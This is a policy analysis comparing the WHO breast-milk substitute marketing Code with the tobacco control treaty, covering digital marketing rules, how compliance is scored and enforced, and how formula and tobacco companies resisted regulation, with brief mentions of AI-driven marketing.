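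Brand stretching means putting a tobacco brand's name, logo or colours on something else, such as clothing, so that people connect the two. Formula companies rely on a similar association when they promote toddler milk. WHO's information sheet describes a streaming series that featured a tobacco company's branding and could be watched in countries that expressly prohibit tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The guidelines recommend that parties ban brand stretching, publicity for tobacco companies' good works and even the companies' campaigns to stop young people smoking, since these also promote the company.

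### Nicotine products without tobacco leaf

The treaty defines tobacco products as those made "entirely or partly" of tobacco leaf for smoking, sucking, chewing or snuffing. In 2003 this definition covered nearly everything tobacco companies sold. They now also sell e-cigarettes, nicotine pouches and devices that heat tobacco instead of burning it.

The ban applies to heated tobacco because it contains leaf, but the electronic device that heats it contains none. In many countries companies advertise the device widely, often on digital platforms that reach across borders. Under the newer 2024 guidelines on Article 13, advertising a device made for consuming a tobacco product also promotes that product, so parties should include such devices in their bans.

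Nicotine itself is harder to bring under the treaty. Governments can argue over whether the treaty covers e-cigarette liquid, because manufacturers can extract the nicotine from tobacco leaf. Synthetic nicotine does not come from the leaf, and WHO's information sheet reports that companies have used synthetic compounds to get round regulation. The sheet describes a ban on tobacco advertising as an obligation for parties, but only asks countries to "consider" one for other nicotine products. A government that wants to go further can cite Article 5, which requires policies for reducing "nicotine addiction".

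### Apps, baby clubs and influencers

Before the internet, according to WHO's 2023 report on digital marketing, restrictions were fairly easy to apply because a few newspapers and broadcasters carried most advertising and a few companies paid for it. Online, companies can pay for search results, product placement, influencer endorsements and "native" advertisements made to resemble ordinary articles. They can also use data about people's behaviour to choose who sees each message.

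Formula companies have moved much of their marketing online. Health Policy Watch's *Assembly Acts Against Digital Marketing of Infant Formula* reports a study across several countries in which mothers said that searching for feeding advice brought them formula promotions. PAHO's *World Breastfeeding Protection Day Webinar* (2026) describes native advertisements inside parenting apps and influencers who present paid promotion as personal advice. It also accuses the industry of mining data to reach vulnerable parents "at their most receptive moments". Baby clubs, which are membership schemes that companies run for parents, make this easier because parents give personal details when they join, and the company can then match its messages to the baby's age.

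The size of the shift is uncertain. The AlphaGalileo opinion piece *Aggressive online baby formula campaigns must end* cites WHO and UNICEF for the claim that formula companies spend "up to" 70% of their marketing budgets on digital tools. That is an upper limit, so we can't infer much from it about a typical company.

None of this is clearly outside the Code. Article 5.1 bans any form of promotion to the public, so it covers advertisements on phones as well as billboards. Contact with mothers is more debatable. Under Article 5.5, marketing staff should not "seek" it, but a company can reply that the mother joined the club herself. The tobacco treaty lists the internet among the media that parties should cover.

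The Code is broad enough to cover much digital formula marketing, and the problem lies more in national laws. Deakin University (2024) reports that in 2022 only 37 of the 144 countries with legal measures on the Code mentioned digital media in them, usually just in a definition of advertising or a general clause. It found that no country comprehensively restricted digital formula marketing. Governments need to know how to apply the rules to platforms, apps and influencers, which the Code's drafters did not anticipate in 1981.

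The Assembly asked for that advice in 2022, and WHO published it in 2023 as *Guidance on regulatory measures aimed at restricting digital marketing of breast-milk substitutes*. WHO concluded that digital channels were fast becoming the main source of exposure to formula promotion, and that this exposure increases purchases and use of the products. The guidance covers everything within the Code's scope, as well as baby foods that are not breast-milk substitutes. According to *Regulating Digital Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes*, an advocacy brief from the Global Breastfeeding Collective, it also covers monitoring, enforcement and marketing from abroad.

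The 2024 tobacco guidelines go into more detail about who is responsible. Under them, parties should require digital platforms to enforce existing bans and prevent the publication of tobacco advertising. Services that host other people's content should have to look for such advertising and remove it, at least after someone has notified them. Depending on national law, a post that shows smoking may count as promotion even if no tobacco company was involved, which matters on social media because users create and share much of the content.

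### The 2025 resolution and AI

The World Health Assembly adopted resolution WHA78.18, *Regulating the digital marketing of breast-milk substitutes*, on 27 May 2025. Brazil and Mexico proposed it. The resolution calls on member states to strengthen their regulation of online formula marketing, taking WHO's 2023 guidance into "full consideration". It also asks them to improve their monitoring, involve the agencies that regulate advertising and communications, and guard against conflicts of interest.

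In the preamble, the Assembly also calls for mandatory rules because "voluntary measures have proven ineffective or insufficient" for putting the Code into practice. The footnote cites a WHO guideline on protecting children from food marketing, so its evidence comes from a related market. The judgement still matters because it is the stated view of WHO's members, who in 1981 had chosen to rely on the moral force of a recommendation.

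The resolution does not amend the Code's articles, and it asks governments to act "in accordance with national context and priorities", so any loophole closes only where a government passes and enforces a law. Health Policy Watch therefore overstated the resolution's effect when it wrote that the Assembly had "finally closed a loophole", as does PAHO when it describes the resolution as expanding the Code. The Assembly endorsed the guidance before anyone knew how well it worked, and asked the Director-General to gather countries' experience with it, summarise the evidence on its effectiveness and report in 2028.

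On 31 July 2026, just before World Breastfeeding Week, PAHO (2026) warned that AI, personalised advertising, influencers and algorithms make it harder to give parents objective information, and that much of this marketing happens out of public view. PAHO did not describe a particular AI product, so the warning is better evidence of concern among health officials than of what companies are already doing. WHO also hopes to use AI against the companies. One of its deputy directors-general told the Assembly in 2025 that WHO was developing tools to help governments identify violations of their laws.

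A formula company's chatbot that answers a mother's questions about feeding and mentions the company's products would test the Code's 1981 wording. The chatbot would probably count as marketing, because the Code's definition includes information services, and recommending the formula would be promotion to the public. But the rules on contact and education apply to marketing personnel, whom the Code defines as "persons". Since a chatbot is not a person and the mother started the conversation, the company could argue that the chatbot may do what its sales staff may not, as long as it doesn't recommend a product.

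### Lists, purposes and effects

The two instruments and their guidance restrict marketing in three ways: they list banned practices, define marketing by its purpose, or define it by its effect.

A list of what is banned is the easiest kind of rule to enforce, because an inspector can check a packet for the word "light" and the company cannot argue about what it meant. But the company can also comply quickly by printing another word. The tobacco guidelines therefore advise governments to avoid lists that are, or could look, exhaustive, and to add a phrase such as "including but not limited to".

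A definition based on purpose can cover marketing methods that nobody foresaw. WHO's 2016 guidance on baby foods treats promotion as including messages "designed to persuade or encourage" people to buy or consume a product, or to make them aware of a brand, so it covers a paid influencer's post without mentioning influencers. The weakness of such a definition is that purpose is hard to prove. A baby club's email about teething may be meant to build brand loyalty, but the company can call it education, and the evidence of its intentions is mostly in its own files.

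The tobacco treaty defines advertising by its "aim, effect or likely effect". A shelf of cigarettes behind the till counts as advertising because it tends to increase sales, whatever the shopkeeper intended. Because a likely effect is enough, regulators don't have to measure those sales. But the definition covers so much that the guidelines had to allow for journalism, art, academic work and political commentary, and for information that companies send to the trade.

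Broad restrictions are easier to accept for tobacco, because governments want fewer people to use it. A leaflet on how to mix formula safely might increase sales, but some parents need it. The Code therefore restricts who may provide this information and specifies what it must include.

A law's definition of advertising, however broad, applies only to the products the law covers. The tobacco treaty's effect test concerns "a tobacco product or tobacco use", so an advertisement for a pouch of synthetic nicotine can fall outside it even if it persuades many people. Later guidance for both industries put more weight on what a product does, such as whether a milk for toddlers can replace breast milk or whether a heating device is made for consuming tobacco. A rule for AI that applied only to products sold as "companions" could be evaded in the same way, since a company could offer much the same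 chatbot as a tutor, a game or a wellness coach.

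## How compliance is monitored and punished

Neither WHO nor the tobacco treaty's Conference of the Parties can inspect a shop or fine a company. A company that gives away formula or puts a cigarette brand on a concert poster faces a penalty only if a government has written the rule into national law, assigned an agency to look for breaches, and given that agency or a court the power to punish them. Many governments have written the rules into law but done little to set up monitoring or penalties.

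### From the Code to national law

WHO, UNICEF and IBFAN review the world's formula marketing laws every two years. For WHO and UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024), they collected legal texts from health ministries, official gazettes and legal databases, and a legal consultant checked each one against a list of the Code's provisions. By March 2024, 146 of WHO's 194 members had put at least part of the Code into law, ten more than in April 2020. About 91% of the world's births are in those countries.

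The compilers judged 33 of the 146 WHO members with legal measures "substantially aligned" with the Code, and those 33 account for 44% of births. Another 40 are moderately aligned, and 73 have only some of the provisions. The other 48 members have no legal measures. These include any country that relies only on voluntary agreements with the companies.

Wealthy countries tend to do badly on this measure. Canada and Japan have no formula marketing law. EU members and affiliated states share a European directive that contains only some of the Code's provisions, which is the main reason 46 countries in WHO's European region have only partial laws. France and the Netherlands, both home to large formula companies, are among them. Fifteen of the 33 countries with the strongest laws are in Africa.

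According to a secondary summary of the latest edition of WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), 148 countries have some legal measure, 37 of them substantially aligned, and 46 have none. That would be two more countries with a legal measure than in 2024, and four more that are substantially aligned. These increases are plausible, since the Director-General's report to WHO's Executive Board, excerpted in IBFAN's *WHO's 158th Executive Board* (2026), lists seven countries that have strengthened their rules since the 2024 edition: Argentina, Benin, Cuba, Indonesia, Kuwait, Senegal and the United Arab Emirates.

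Small changes in these totals can come from record-keeping as well as from new laws. WHO Western Pacific's *Breastfeeding for a sustainable start in life* (2026) lists eight countries in the region with substantially aligned laws in February 2026, compared with five in the 2024 report. But the 2024 tables had listed Mongolia, a Western Pacific country with a strong law, under Europe. The regional office also acknowledges that some countries had found older, previously uncounted laws. Singapore entered the global total in 2024 in the same way, through food regulations dating from 2019.

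Governments also weaken or lose laws they already have. Azerbaijan passed a law in 2003 that followed much of the Code. In 2016 it removed the bans on special sales displays, formula sponsorship of events and pictures of children on formula packets. A company there can now advertise formula widely if it holds a food safety certificate. Pakistan had a national ordinance from 2002, but a constitutional amendment in 2010 made the provinces responsible for the subject, and four of them had to pass their own acts between 2012 and 2015.

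### How the alignment score is built

WHO and UNICEF label each law in the status report according to its score out of 100. A law that scores 75 or more is "substantially aligned," one that scores 50 to 74 is "moderately aligned," and one that scores lower has "some provisions." The points are divided among seven categories, and few countries earn full marks in most of them.

| Category | Maximum points | Countries with full marks, 2024 | Countries with any marks, 2024 |
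|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | 20 | 30 | 146 |
| Monitoring and enforcement | 10 | 17 | 101 |
| Information and educational materials | 10 | 2 | 118 |
| Promotion to the public | 20 | 43 | 132 |
| Promotion in health facilities | 10 | 83 | 92 |
| Dealings with health workers and health systems | 15 | 2 | 95 |
| Labelling | 15 | 2 | 139 |

The scoring is fairly strict within each category. A ban on advertising earns 7 points, but none if the law exempts some kinds of advertising. A ban on sponsoring doctors' meetings earns 4 points only if it covers the meeting itself, so a law that just stops companies paying for individual doctors to attend earns none. Only 22 countries ban sponsorship of the meetings themselves, while 115 ban promotional devices in shops. The products category gives 4 points each for covering milks up to 6, 12 and 36 months, other foods for babies, and bottles and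 teats. Only 38 countries clearly cover milks up to 36 months, so most countries leave at least some of the toddler milk market open to promotion.

Enforcement provisions earn a law at most 10 of 100 points: 5 for defining sanctions, 3 for identifying who is responsible for monitoring and 2 for requiring that monitors be independent of commercial influence. A law with none of these could still score 90 and be "substantially aligned". The score gives no points for setting out how inspectors should look for violations or how an authority should impose a penalty. It therefore measures how closely a legal text resembles the Code, and a high score is weak evidence about what happens in shops and clinics. Countries in the top group report more exclusive breastfeeding, 54% on average against 24% where there is no law, according to PMNCH's *World Breastfeeding Week* (2026), but those averages can't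 separate the law's effect from other differences between the countries.

Scores also depend on how assessors read unclear laws. *Law matters* (2023), a study of eight South Asian countries by staff of UNICEF and the nutrition programme Alive & Thrive, disagrees with the 2022 status report, which credited Bangladesh with covering milks up to 60 months. The researchers found no clear basis for this in the text, which defines a breast-milk substitute as food for a child up to six months old and puts products for older babies under a separate heading, "infant foods", with no upper age limit. They think companies will prefer the narrow reading. Bangladesh scored 79, so losing the 8 points for milks beyond six months would take it to 71 and out of the top group.

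WHO and UNICEF may also understate some countries' rules. They warn that they may have missed relevant provisions in general advertising or consumer law, and that some governments may keep their enforcement procedures in documents the two agencies did not receive.

### Inspectors and sanctions on paper

Of the 146 countries with formula laws in 2024, 86 (59%) had identified who was responsible for monitoring, but only 24 (16%) had set out how to do it. The source report's summary gives the second percentage as 24%. Ninety-three countries (64%) had defined sanctions, but only 27 had set a procedure for imposing them. Only 17 required monitoring and enforcement to be independent, transparent and free from commercial influence.

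Europe lowers these figures. Only 12% of European countries with formula laws say who monitors compliance in the texts WHO and UNICEF examined, compared with at least 68% in every other region. The European directive leaves monitoring to each member state, and WHO and UNICEF have no information on what those states have done. Some of them probably have inspectors, so the global figures somewhat understate how many countries have assigned someone to monitor compliance.

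The lack of an enforcement procedure matters because formula marketing involves several government departments. A health ministry may have the power to forbid formula advertising but is unlikely to have power over broadcasters, billboard owners and websites. Someone has to receive a complaint, check it, decide whether there was a violation, and then issue a warning, order or fine, or prosecute. If the law assigns none of these tasks, each agency can reasonably assume that another is responsible.

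Monitoring also costs money. Soon after WHO and UNICEF set up their monitoring network in the mid-2010s, Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported that only 32 countries had a monitoring mechanism and that few of these were fully functional. Fewer than half of the countries with a formal mechanism published their results, and six had a dedicated budget. The 32 are working systems, or at least systems that governments reported, while the 2024 count of 86 covers legal provisions, so the two figures are not comparable. But the gap is a reason to be careful about assuming that a monitor named in a law is at work.

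WHO and UNICEF also advise that fines should reflect the violator's resources, because an amount that would ruin a corner shop would barely affect a multinational. Fines should also rise for repeat offences. Governments can suspend a product's registration, hold individual managers liable, order a recall, or make a company pay for advertising that corrects its earlier claims. For online promotion, WHO and UNICEF suggest requiring the platform to take the material down, with a smaller penalty for a platform that refuses than for the manufacturer that placed it. India's law on infant milk substitutes allows approved voluntary organisations to file criminal complaints themselves, which gives campaigners a route to court when officials are slow.

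### Who watches the formula companies

Under the Code, both governments and companies should monitor formula marketing. According to UNICEF's *What I Should Know About 'the Code'* (2023), the public should also report violations to the company and the authorities. Companies have sometimes made a show of checking themselves, as Nestlé did when it set up its own audit commission in 1982, but much of the published evidence has come from campaigners.

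IBFAN's volunteers and member groups photograph displays and labels and collect leaflets, gifts and advertisements. Its legal centre in Penang, Malaysia, compares the material with the Code and later resolutions, and IBFAN then publishes the violations company by company. The 2017 compilation contained nearly 800 violations by 28 companies in 79 countries. There is usually a photograph to prove that a practice exists, but this method can't show how common the practice is. Volunteers do not sample shops at random, and a country with an active group will report more violations than a country with none, even if companies behave the same way in both.

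The companies' main objection is to the standard that IBFAN applies. UNICEF's guide notes that manufacturers often cite only the 1981 text and ignore the stricter resolutions that followed. For years they also argued that the Code covered only formula for babies under six months. On that reading, much of what IBFAN has on file, including most advertisements for toddler milk, would not violate the Code. UNICEF calls the argument incorrect, but a company that disagrees faces no legal consequences unless national law adopts UNICEF's view.

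WHO and UNICEF tried to make monitoring more systematic through NetCode, a network that also includes IBFAN, Helen Keller International, Save the Children, academic centres and some governments. Its 2017 toolkit contains a protocol for a permanent national monitoring system, with a short form for recording each violation and software for combining the reports. Under the protocol, governments should give monitors enough authority and money, shield them from outside pressure and publish what they find. A second protocol covers periodic surveys, in which researchers interview mothers and health workers and inspect clinics, shops, labels and media.

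Surveys of this kind can show how common such marketing is, which IBFAN's photographs cannot, because researchers choose whom to ask. In a separate survey for WHO and UNICEF, covering 8,500 parents and pregnant women in Bangladesh, China, Mexico, Morocco, Nigeria, South Africa, Britain and Vietnam, 51% reported that formula companies had targeted them. A company can object that the answers depend on memory, and that people may not distinguish a company's message from a shop's or a doctor's. That is a fair objection to any one answer, but it applies less to a general pattern, and poor recall would also lead people to forget marketing that did reach them.

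The Access to Nutrition Initiative, a foundation in the Netherlands, ranks the companies. It scores each company's written marketing policies and how it manages them, then combines this with studies of its products and promotions in selected countries. Danone came first in the 2018 ranking, meeting 46% of the standard, and Nestlé came second with 45%. Investors can use the ranking, which makes it harder for a company to ignore than a campaigner's file. The leading companies' policies covered fewer products than the full Code and were looser in countries they regarded as lower-risk, where they preferred to follow local law. They could therefore complain of losing marks for marketing that was legal where it took place.

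Marketing on phones is harder to monitor with any of these methods, because few outsiders see it. The Director-General's report describes how WHO has brought campaigners and academics together to compare ways of finding it, including software that tracks social media posts, screenshots from people's phones, AI analysis of online content, and reports from users.

Public reporting on the Code may also decrease. One proposal in WHO's governance reform would end the biennial report on formula marketing in 2026. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, the British government supports reducing overlapping reports and points out that states could still ask for further ones. Reports would then depend on a request, whereas the Code's drafters made reporting in even-numbered years one of its few firm duties.

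### How parties to the tobacco treaty report on themselves

The tobacco treaty requires more of governments than the Code does, but it relies even more on what they report about themselves. Under Article 21, each party must report periodically on the measures it has taken, the obstacles it has met, and the money and technical help it has given or received. The first report is due within two years of the treaty taking effect for that party. In practice, governments complete a standard questionnaire before each regular meeting of the Conference of the Parties, and the secretariat combines the answers into a global progress report.

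Nobody inspects countries to check the answers they report under the tobacco treaty. This matters more because some questions require judgement, such as whether a country has a "comprehensive" advertising ban. In the 2018 round, around seven in ten parties reported having one. WHO grades the laws itself for a separate report on the tobacco epidemic, and for the same year it counted only 48 countries with a complete ban. Most of the difference probably comes from definitions. A government that has banned television advertising, billboards and sponsorship may sincerely call its ban comprehensive, while WHO also looks for bans on free samples, price promotions and brand stretching. WHO's count had risen to 66 by 2022, still well under half of the treaty's parties.

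A government that reports late, or fails to ban tobacco advertising within the five years the treaty allows, faces no penalty, because the treaty has no fines and no compliance committee that can suspend a member's rights. Parties should settle disputes about the treaty through negotiation, mediation or similar means, and may choose to accept binding arbitration in advance. A government also has little reason to start a dispute over another country's tobacco advertising unless it reaches its own people.

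Campaign groups partly make up for this by writing shadow reports, which assess the same articles as the official reports using evidence gathered outside government. The Framework Convention Alliance, the coalition of campaign groups that had followed the negotiations, began publishing a series in 2007. Groups have since concentrated on the duty to protect tobacco policy from the industry, where official answers are least reliable because a government would have to report on its own ministers' meetings with the companies. A civil society index of industry interference covered 33 countries in its first edition in 2019 and 90 in 2023. Like the IBFAN reports, these assessments come from people with a declared aim, and they cover only countries where somebody is willing to do the work.

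Bad publicity is therefore the main sanction against a state under either instrument. It works best on governments that care about their standing among health ministries and have already roughly decided what they want to do, and less well on governments that own a cigarette company.

### An idle law in Afghanistan and a fine in California

Afghanistan's 2009 formula regulation scores 92 out of 100, making it one of the strongest in the world on paper. It bans health claims on infant and follow-up formula, prohibits nearly all pictures on labels, and keeps free supplies and company events out of clinics. It also provides for independent monitoring, through a national committee that "shall appoint Professionals as monitors". The South Asian study could not establish whether the committee had ever appointed any, and concludes that companies are relatively free to break the rules "with impunity".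 The number of unpunished violations is unknown because the monitors were supposed to count them.

The study found the same weakness across the region. Companies widely violate the Code, even though seven of the eight countries have put it into law to some degree. The study also found that, in the four countries with sales data, formula sales were highest in health facilities and pharmacies, where an inspector could go and where most Code-based laws already restrict promotion.

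The United States is not a party to the tobacco treaty, but its states can enforce some limits on tobacco marketing through a 1998 settlement. In it, the biggest cigarette makers promised 46 states, among other things, not to target young people in their advertising. California sued R.J. Reynolds for breaking that promise by advertising cigarettes in magazines with many teenage readers. In 2002 a judge in San Diego found that the company had exposed young people to its advertising about as much as the adult smokers it was supposed to reach, and fined it $20 million. An appeal court agreed that the company had broken the settlement but ordered the size of the fine to be reconsidered, and in 2004 the company agreed to pay $17.25 million.

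Unlike Afghanistan, California had a clear right to sue, a binding text signed by the company itself, money to pursue the case for years, and good evidence. The magazines were public and market researchers already measured how many teenagers read them, so the state did not need an internal memo admitting that the company wanted teenage customers. An advertisement that each person sees alone on a phone leaves no comparable public record, unless the law requires the company or the platform to keep one.

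## How formula and tobacco companies resisted and adapted

California punished R.J. Reynolds for breaking a rule the company had already accepted. Formula and tobacco companies also tried to influence governments that were still deciding whether to have a rule and what to put in it. They wrote their own codes and found other people to argue for them, and Nestlé appointed its own auditor.

### Codes the companies wrote for themselves

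According to the Heritage Foundation's summary, the formula makers said in their 1975 code of ethics that breastfeeding was preferable, called for clearly worded instructions and stressed the need for clean water. Six paragraphs of the code set rules for mothercraft nurses.

A week before the 1981 vote, the Heritage Foundation cited the industry's code of ethics and the policies of individual companies as proof that the industry could regulate itself and that a UN code was unnecessary. Some of those policies had changed what companies did. Nestlé and Bristol-Myers had stopped using mothercraft nurses, and Bristol-Myers had hired an outside firm to check that it was not advertising to consumers in developing countries. But the companies had already faced years of campaigning, so these changes are weak evidence of what they would have done without that pressure.

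From 1999 to 2001, the tobacco companies British American Tobacco (BAT), Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International worked on a scheme called Project Cerberus. According to *Project Cerberus* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2008), they wanted a voluntary global regime as an alternative to the tobacco treaty. All three would follow one marketing code, submit to independent audits, and shift public attention to preventing youth smoking. In September 2001, while governments were still negotiating the treaty, the companies published their International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards without the independent audit, which would have let outsiders check whether they complied.

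Few people in public health took the offer seriously. Brundtland, still WHO's Director-General, said there was "no evidence that tobacco companies are capable of self-regulation" (UN News, 2001). WHO's *Member states need to take action against tobacco advertising* called the initiative neither new nor effective. The British government's earlier voluntary agreement with the manufacturers had lapsed, and its health department told Marketing Week (*Government rebuffs tobacco ad standards*) that it was unlikely to accept another when it had promised voters a ban.

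Voluntary measures brought tobacco companies modest gains. In *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012) studied the companies' internal files and found that these measures seemed to help them win acceptance as participants in some national debates, but found no sign of a substantive effect on the treaty talks.

BAT still presents the 2001 standards as the start of its current rules. According to BAT's *Responsible marketing*, its marketing code now covers nicotine products as well as tobacco. In 2008 BBC television journalists caught the company breaking its own standards in Malawi, Mauritius and Nigeria, according to CorpWatch's *Absolving Your Sins and CYA*. It was advertising and selling single cigarettes, which children can afford more easily than a packet, and sponsoring branded concerts with no age limit. The companies had dropped the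 audit body seven years earlier. Voluntary commitments by AI companies raise the same question of who checks them.

### Nestlé's audit commission

In 1982 Nestlé set up the Nestlé Infant Formula Audit Commission to audit its formula marketing and investigate allegations that the company had broken the Code or a country's own rules. Edmund Muskie, a former senator and secretary of state, led the commission, and its members included scientists and clergy. Nestlé described it as independent. According to the Minnesota Historical Society, the commission also ruled on accusations submitted by the boycott's organisers and recommended what Nestlé should do.

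Because few countries had national codes, Nestlé sent its staff instructions on how to follow the WHO Code where no law applied. By the end of 1983, only 25 of WHO's 157 member states had a national code, according to McGraw Hill's textbook case *Nestle The Infant Formula Controversy*. In October 1982 the Muskie commission recommended changes to the instructions, and Nestlé revised them. Staff now had to apply the Code to formula for children of any age and discourage shops from promoting it. They could no longer routinely give health workers samples for their own children.

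Muskie presented these changes at a press conference on 14 October 1982 and said that Nestlé had responded positively. Under questioning, he said the commission could not give the company a clean bill of health in the field, "because we do not monitor the field". Millar's *Nestle Claiming New Reforms* reports that on the same day INFACT, which ran the boycott, announced 30 violations in eight countries, including free samples, promotion to mothers in hospitals and lobbying against national laws. The commission could compare Nestlé's instructions with the Code and look into complaints, but it would miss any violation that nobody reported.

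The commission's defenders pointed to its results. Muskie and Greenwald (1986), in *The Nestle Infant Formula Audit Commission as a Model*, called it a risky innovation that was instrumental in settling the controversy. The AFT, an American teachers' union, passed a resolution that matched Nestlé's instructions to the Code article by article, covering nurses, hospital supplies and samples. The commission got Nestlé to rewrite its rules within months, when most governments had done nothing. Nestlé also benefited, because the AFT and the Church of the Brethren left the boycott.

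The critics' strongest evidence came from hospitals and clinics. INFACT sent people through several countries to observe Nestlé's staff, and Clarkson (1984), in *The Taming of Nestle*, writes that the company's practices in the field "routinely violated" its stated policy. Clarkson had sat on INFACT's advisory board for two years, so he was hardly neutral, but he concedes that Nestlé made steady progress from 1982. The AFT's comparison could not settle the matter, because it only compared one document with another.

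### The 1984 settlement

In December 1983 the boycott committee reduced its case to four demands: that Nestlé limit free formula in hospitals to babies who could not be breastfed, end personal gifts to health workers, correct misleading literature, and put clear warnings about bottle feeding on its labels. A few days before the committee announced them, INFACT's chairman, Douglas Johnson, happened to meet a Nestlé executive, Niels Christiansen, on a train from New York to Washington. They held twelve secret meetings in six weeks and agreed to let UNICEF decide any points they could not settle themselves.

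In January 1984 the two sides announced that the boycott was suspended pending six months of monitoring, and the committee ended it that October. In their joint statement, the boycotters commended Nestlé for "taking the leadership role" in the industry's compliance. Nestlé's subsidiary Stouffer sent the statement to the American Library Association, whose members had voted to support the boycott, and asked it to repeal that resolution and support Nestlé just as strongly. A copy of the statement is in the correspondence of the association's director (Wedgeworth, 1984). The United Church of Canada's *Termination of the Nestle Boycott* (1984) also calls Nestlé the industry leader.

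The promise applied only to developing countries, because the original boycott had demanded only that. European groups, some of which had only recently started their own boycotts, complained that the North Americans had settled without them.

Christiansen said the boycott "was not an issue" and had never shown up in sales. He credited UNICEF's mediation and the decision of the Church of the Brethren and most Methodists to stop boycotting. Johnson credited the pressure, especially from the campaign centres in Chicago and Boston that had got Nestlé's Taster's Choice coffee removed from some stores. Clarkson supports Johnson with figures from the business press. In 1978 Nestlé hoped to raise the American share of its sales from 18% to 30% by 1982, but in 1983 the share was 19%. The target was ambitious, though, and Nestlé may have missed it for other reasons.

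Neither negotiator cited the Muskie commission as a reason for the settlement. The commission may still have helped indirectly if it persuaded the churches that Nestlé was changing.

### Free supplies and the second boycott

The demand about free hospital supplies was the most controversial of the four, and Nestlé made its largest concession on it, according to Clarkson's *Nestle boycott suspended* (1984). The Code allows companies to donate formula to institutions, but only for infants "who have to be fed on breast-milk substitutes". A hospital that receives a steady free supply has little reason to check which infants need it.

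IBFAN surveyed fourteen countries during 1984 and found more than 400 violations, 159 of them involving samples and supplies. Nestlé had improved but was still committing violations. One of its representatives in the Philippines donated 16 cans of formula to a medical centre and copied down which milk each patient had been prescribed. Nestlé's rivals had not promised to stop giving out free supplies. Multinational Monitor's *Babies At Risk* (1984), which prints extracts from the survey, reports that Wyeth began supplying large quantities of free formula to Peruvian hospitals in March 1984, two months after Nestlé had agreed to stop. A company that gives up a form of marketing on its own can lose customers to competitors that keep using it, so it has reason to want a rule that binds everyone or to resume the practice.

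In 1985 a WHO/UNICEF expert committee called for an end to free and subsidised formula in maternity wards, and the World Health Assembly passed a non-binding resolution against free supplies in May 1986.

The boycott's organisers had split by then. INFACT decided in 1985 to campaign against General Electric's role in making nuclear weapons, and the staff who wanted to keep campaigning on formula founded Action for Corporate Accountability. In June 1988 the new group told Nestlé and American Home Products, Wyeth's parent company, to stop giving formula to hospitals or face another boycott. WABA dates the second boycott to 4 October 1988, four years to the day after the first one ended, though the Minnesota Historical Society gives 1989.

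### Letting others make the case

By 1980, Nestlé's executives had concluded that the company could not defend itself convincingly in public. In an internal memo, vice-president Ernest Saunders recommended "third party rebuttals of the activists' case". *Influence Peddling, Nestle Style* (Ratner, 1981) reports that a Nestlé executive in Switzerland leaked the memo. Saunders wanted to encourage the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative institute in Washington, and the journalist Herman Nickel, who was writing a study of the controversy for the center. Nickel had been assured that no money for the study would come from the formula industry.

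Nestlé gave the institute $25,000 that year, about 5% of its budget and more than any other company. The institute reprinted an article in which Nickel attacked the boycott's supporters, and formula makers bought more than 100,000 reprints. According to the memo, the head of Nestlé's American subsidiary was concerned that Nestlé "should not be seen to be the dominant subscriber". A company spokesperson replied that it was not, and the institute's director denied that donors influenced his work. Nickel had started before Nestlé gave any money, so the payments cannot explain why he took up the subject, but the memo shows that Nestlé wanted the support without the public connection.

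Nestlé also tried to isolate radical activists from mainstream Christians by holding formal talks with church leaders, according to *Have Faith in Business* (2023), a history of how the company handled its religious critics. Rafael Pagan, the crisis manager Nestlé hired in 1981 according to the book, later turned this approach into a theory: isolate the radicals, re-educate the idealists and negotiate with the realists.

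Tobacco companies used third parties on a larger scale. Weishaar and colleagues reviewed more than 4,500 internal documents and found 1,366 of them relevant to the treaty. One of the companies' most useful allies was the International Tobacco Growers Association, which they had founded and which spoke publicly for farmers in poor countries. In 1999 a BAT manager wrote that the association was supposed to be working for the company "at extreme arms length" and that he always aimed at "ensuring that we are in the ITGA's driver's seat". The association's job was to persuade governments to ask for time-consuming studies of the treaty's economic effects.

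The economist Roger Bate, who had long-standing ties to the tobacco industry, proposed bringing malaria researchers together to create tension between poor and rich countries over WHO's priorities. He thought the companies could "divide our opponents and win". Philip Morris welcomed the idea. Soon afterwards, BAT's chairman contrasted tobacco control with the "real issues" of poor countries, such as malnutrition and infant mortality. Japan Tobacco commissioned the philosopher Roger Scruton to write against international bureaucracy.

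The companies encouraged economic, trade and justice ministries to take an interest in what health ministries were negotiating, and regarded the tactic as a success in Britain, Germany and Japan. In Argentina, after industry lobbying, two resolutions ruled out signing any treaty that would regulate local tobacco production and consumption. This may help explain why Argentina never ratified the convention.

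The files also show that what companies said differed from what they believed. Two legal opinions that BAT paid for concluded that WHO had the power to negotiate the treaty, but according to *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, the company kept questioning that power. Philip Morris publicly stressed its common ground with WHO while looking for allies who could "be more aggressive in opposing" the treaty.

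Tobacco lobbying continued after the treaty took effect. In July 2017 Reuters reported, from internal files of Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, that company executives had worked from a hotel about an hour from the 2016 Conference of the Parties near Delhi. Without the organisers' knowledge, they met privately with delegates, including some from Vietnam. The company also wanted governments to send fewer health officials to the conference and more people from other ministries. It replied that talking to governments was a normal part of business in a regulated industry.

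### The campaign against the Philippine rules

The Philippines adopted the Milk Code, a law based on the Code, in 1986. In 2004 its health department began drafting stricter rules because, it said, companies were exploiting "loopholes and gaps". The draft included heavier penalties and bans on health claims, pictures of babies and gifts to health workers. It went through public consultations and 19 revisions, some at the industry's request. *Breastfeeding, first-food systems and corporate power* (Baker, Zambrano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the companies' response from letters, court records and interviews.

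The main opponent was the Pharmaceutical and Healthcare Association of the Philippines, a lobby group for Abbott, Mead Johnson, Wyeth and others. In January 2006 its chief executive wrote to President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, saying that the rules were unconstitutional and could expose the country to trade sanctions. The association's president told a congressional committee that two members had doubts about planned investments. On the same day, the trade department wrote to the committee's chairman, warning that the rules might cost jobs and infringe consumers' right to information and choice.

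The health secretary signed the rules in May 2006. In July the association asked the Supreme Court to suspend them, and estimated that compliance would cost $192 million. The court at first refused. On 1 August the head of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote to President Arroyo that the rules would damage investors' confidence, and on 15 August the court reversed itself. The letter went to the president and not to the judges, so the timing alone does not show that it changed the decision.

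In October 2007 the court upheld most of the rules, but the companies' case had delayed them by almost fourteen months. The court struck out the total ban on advertising and the new administrative penalties, saying the legislature would have to amend the Milk Code to introduce them.

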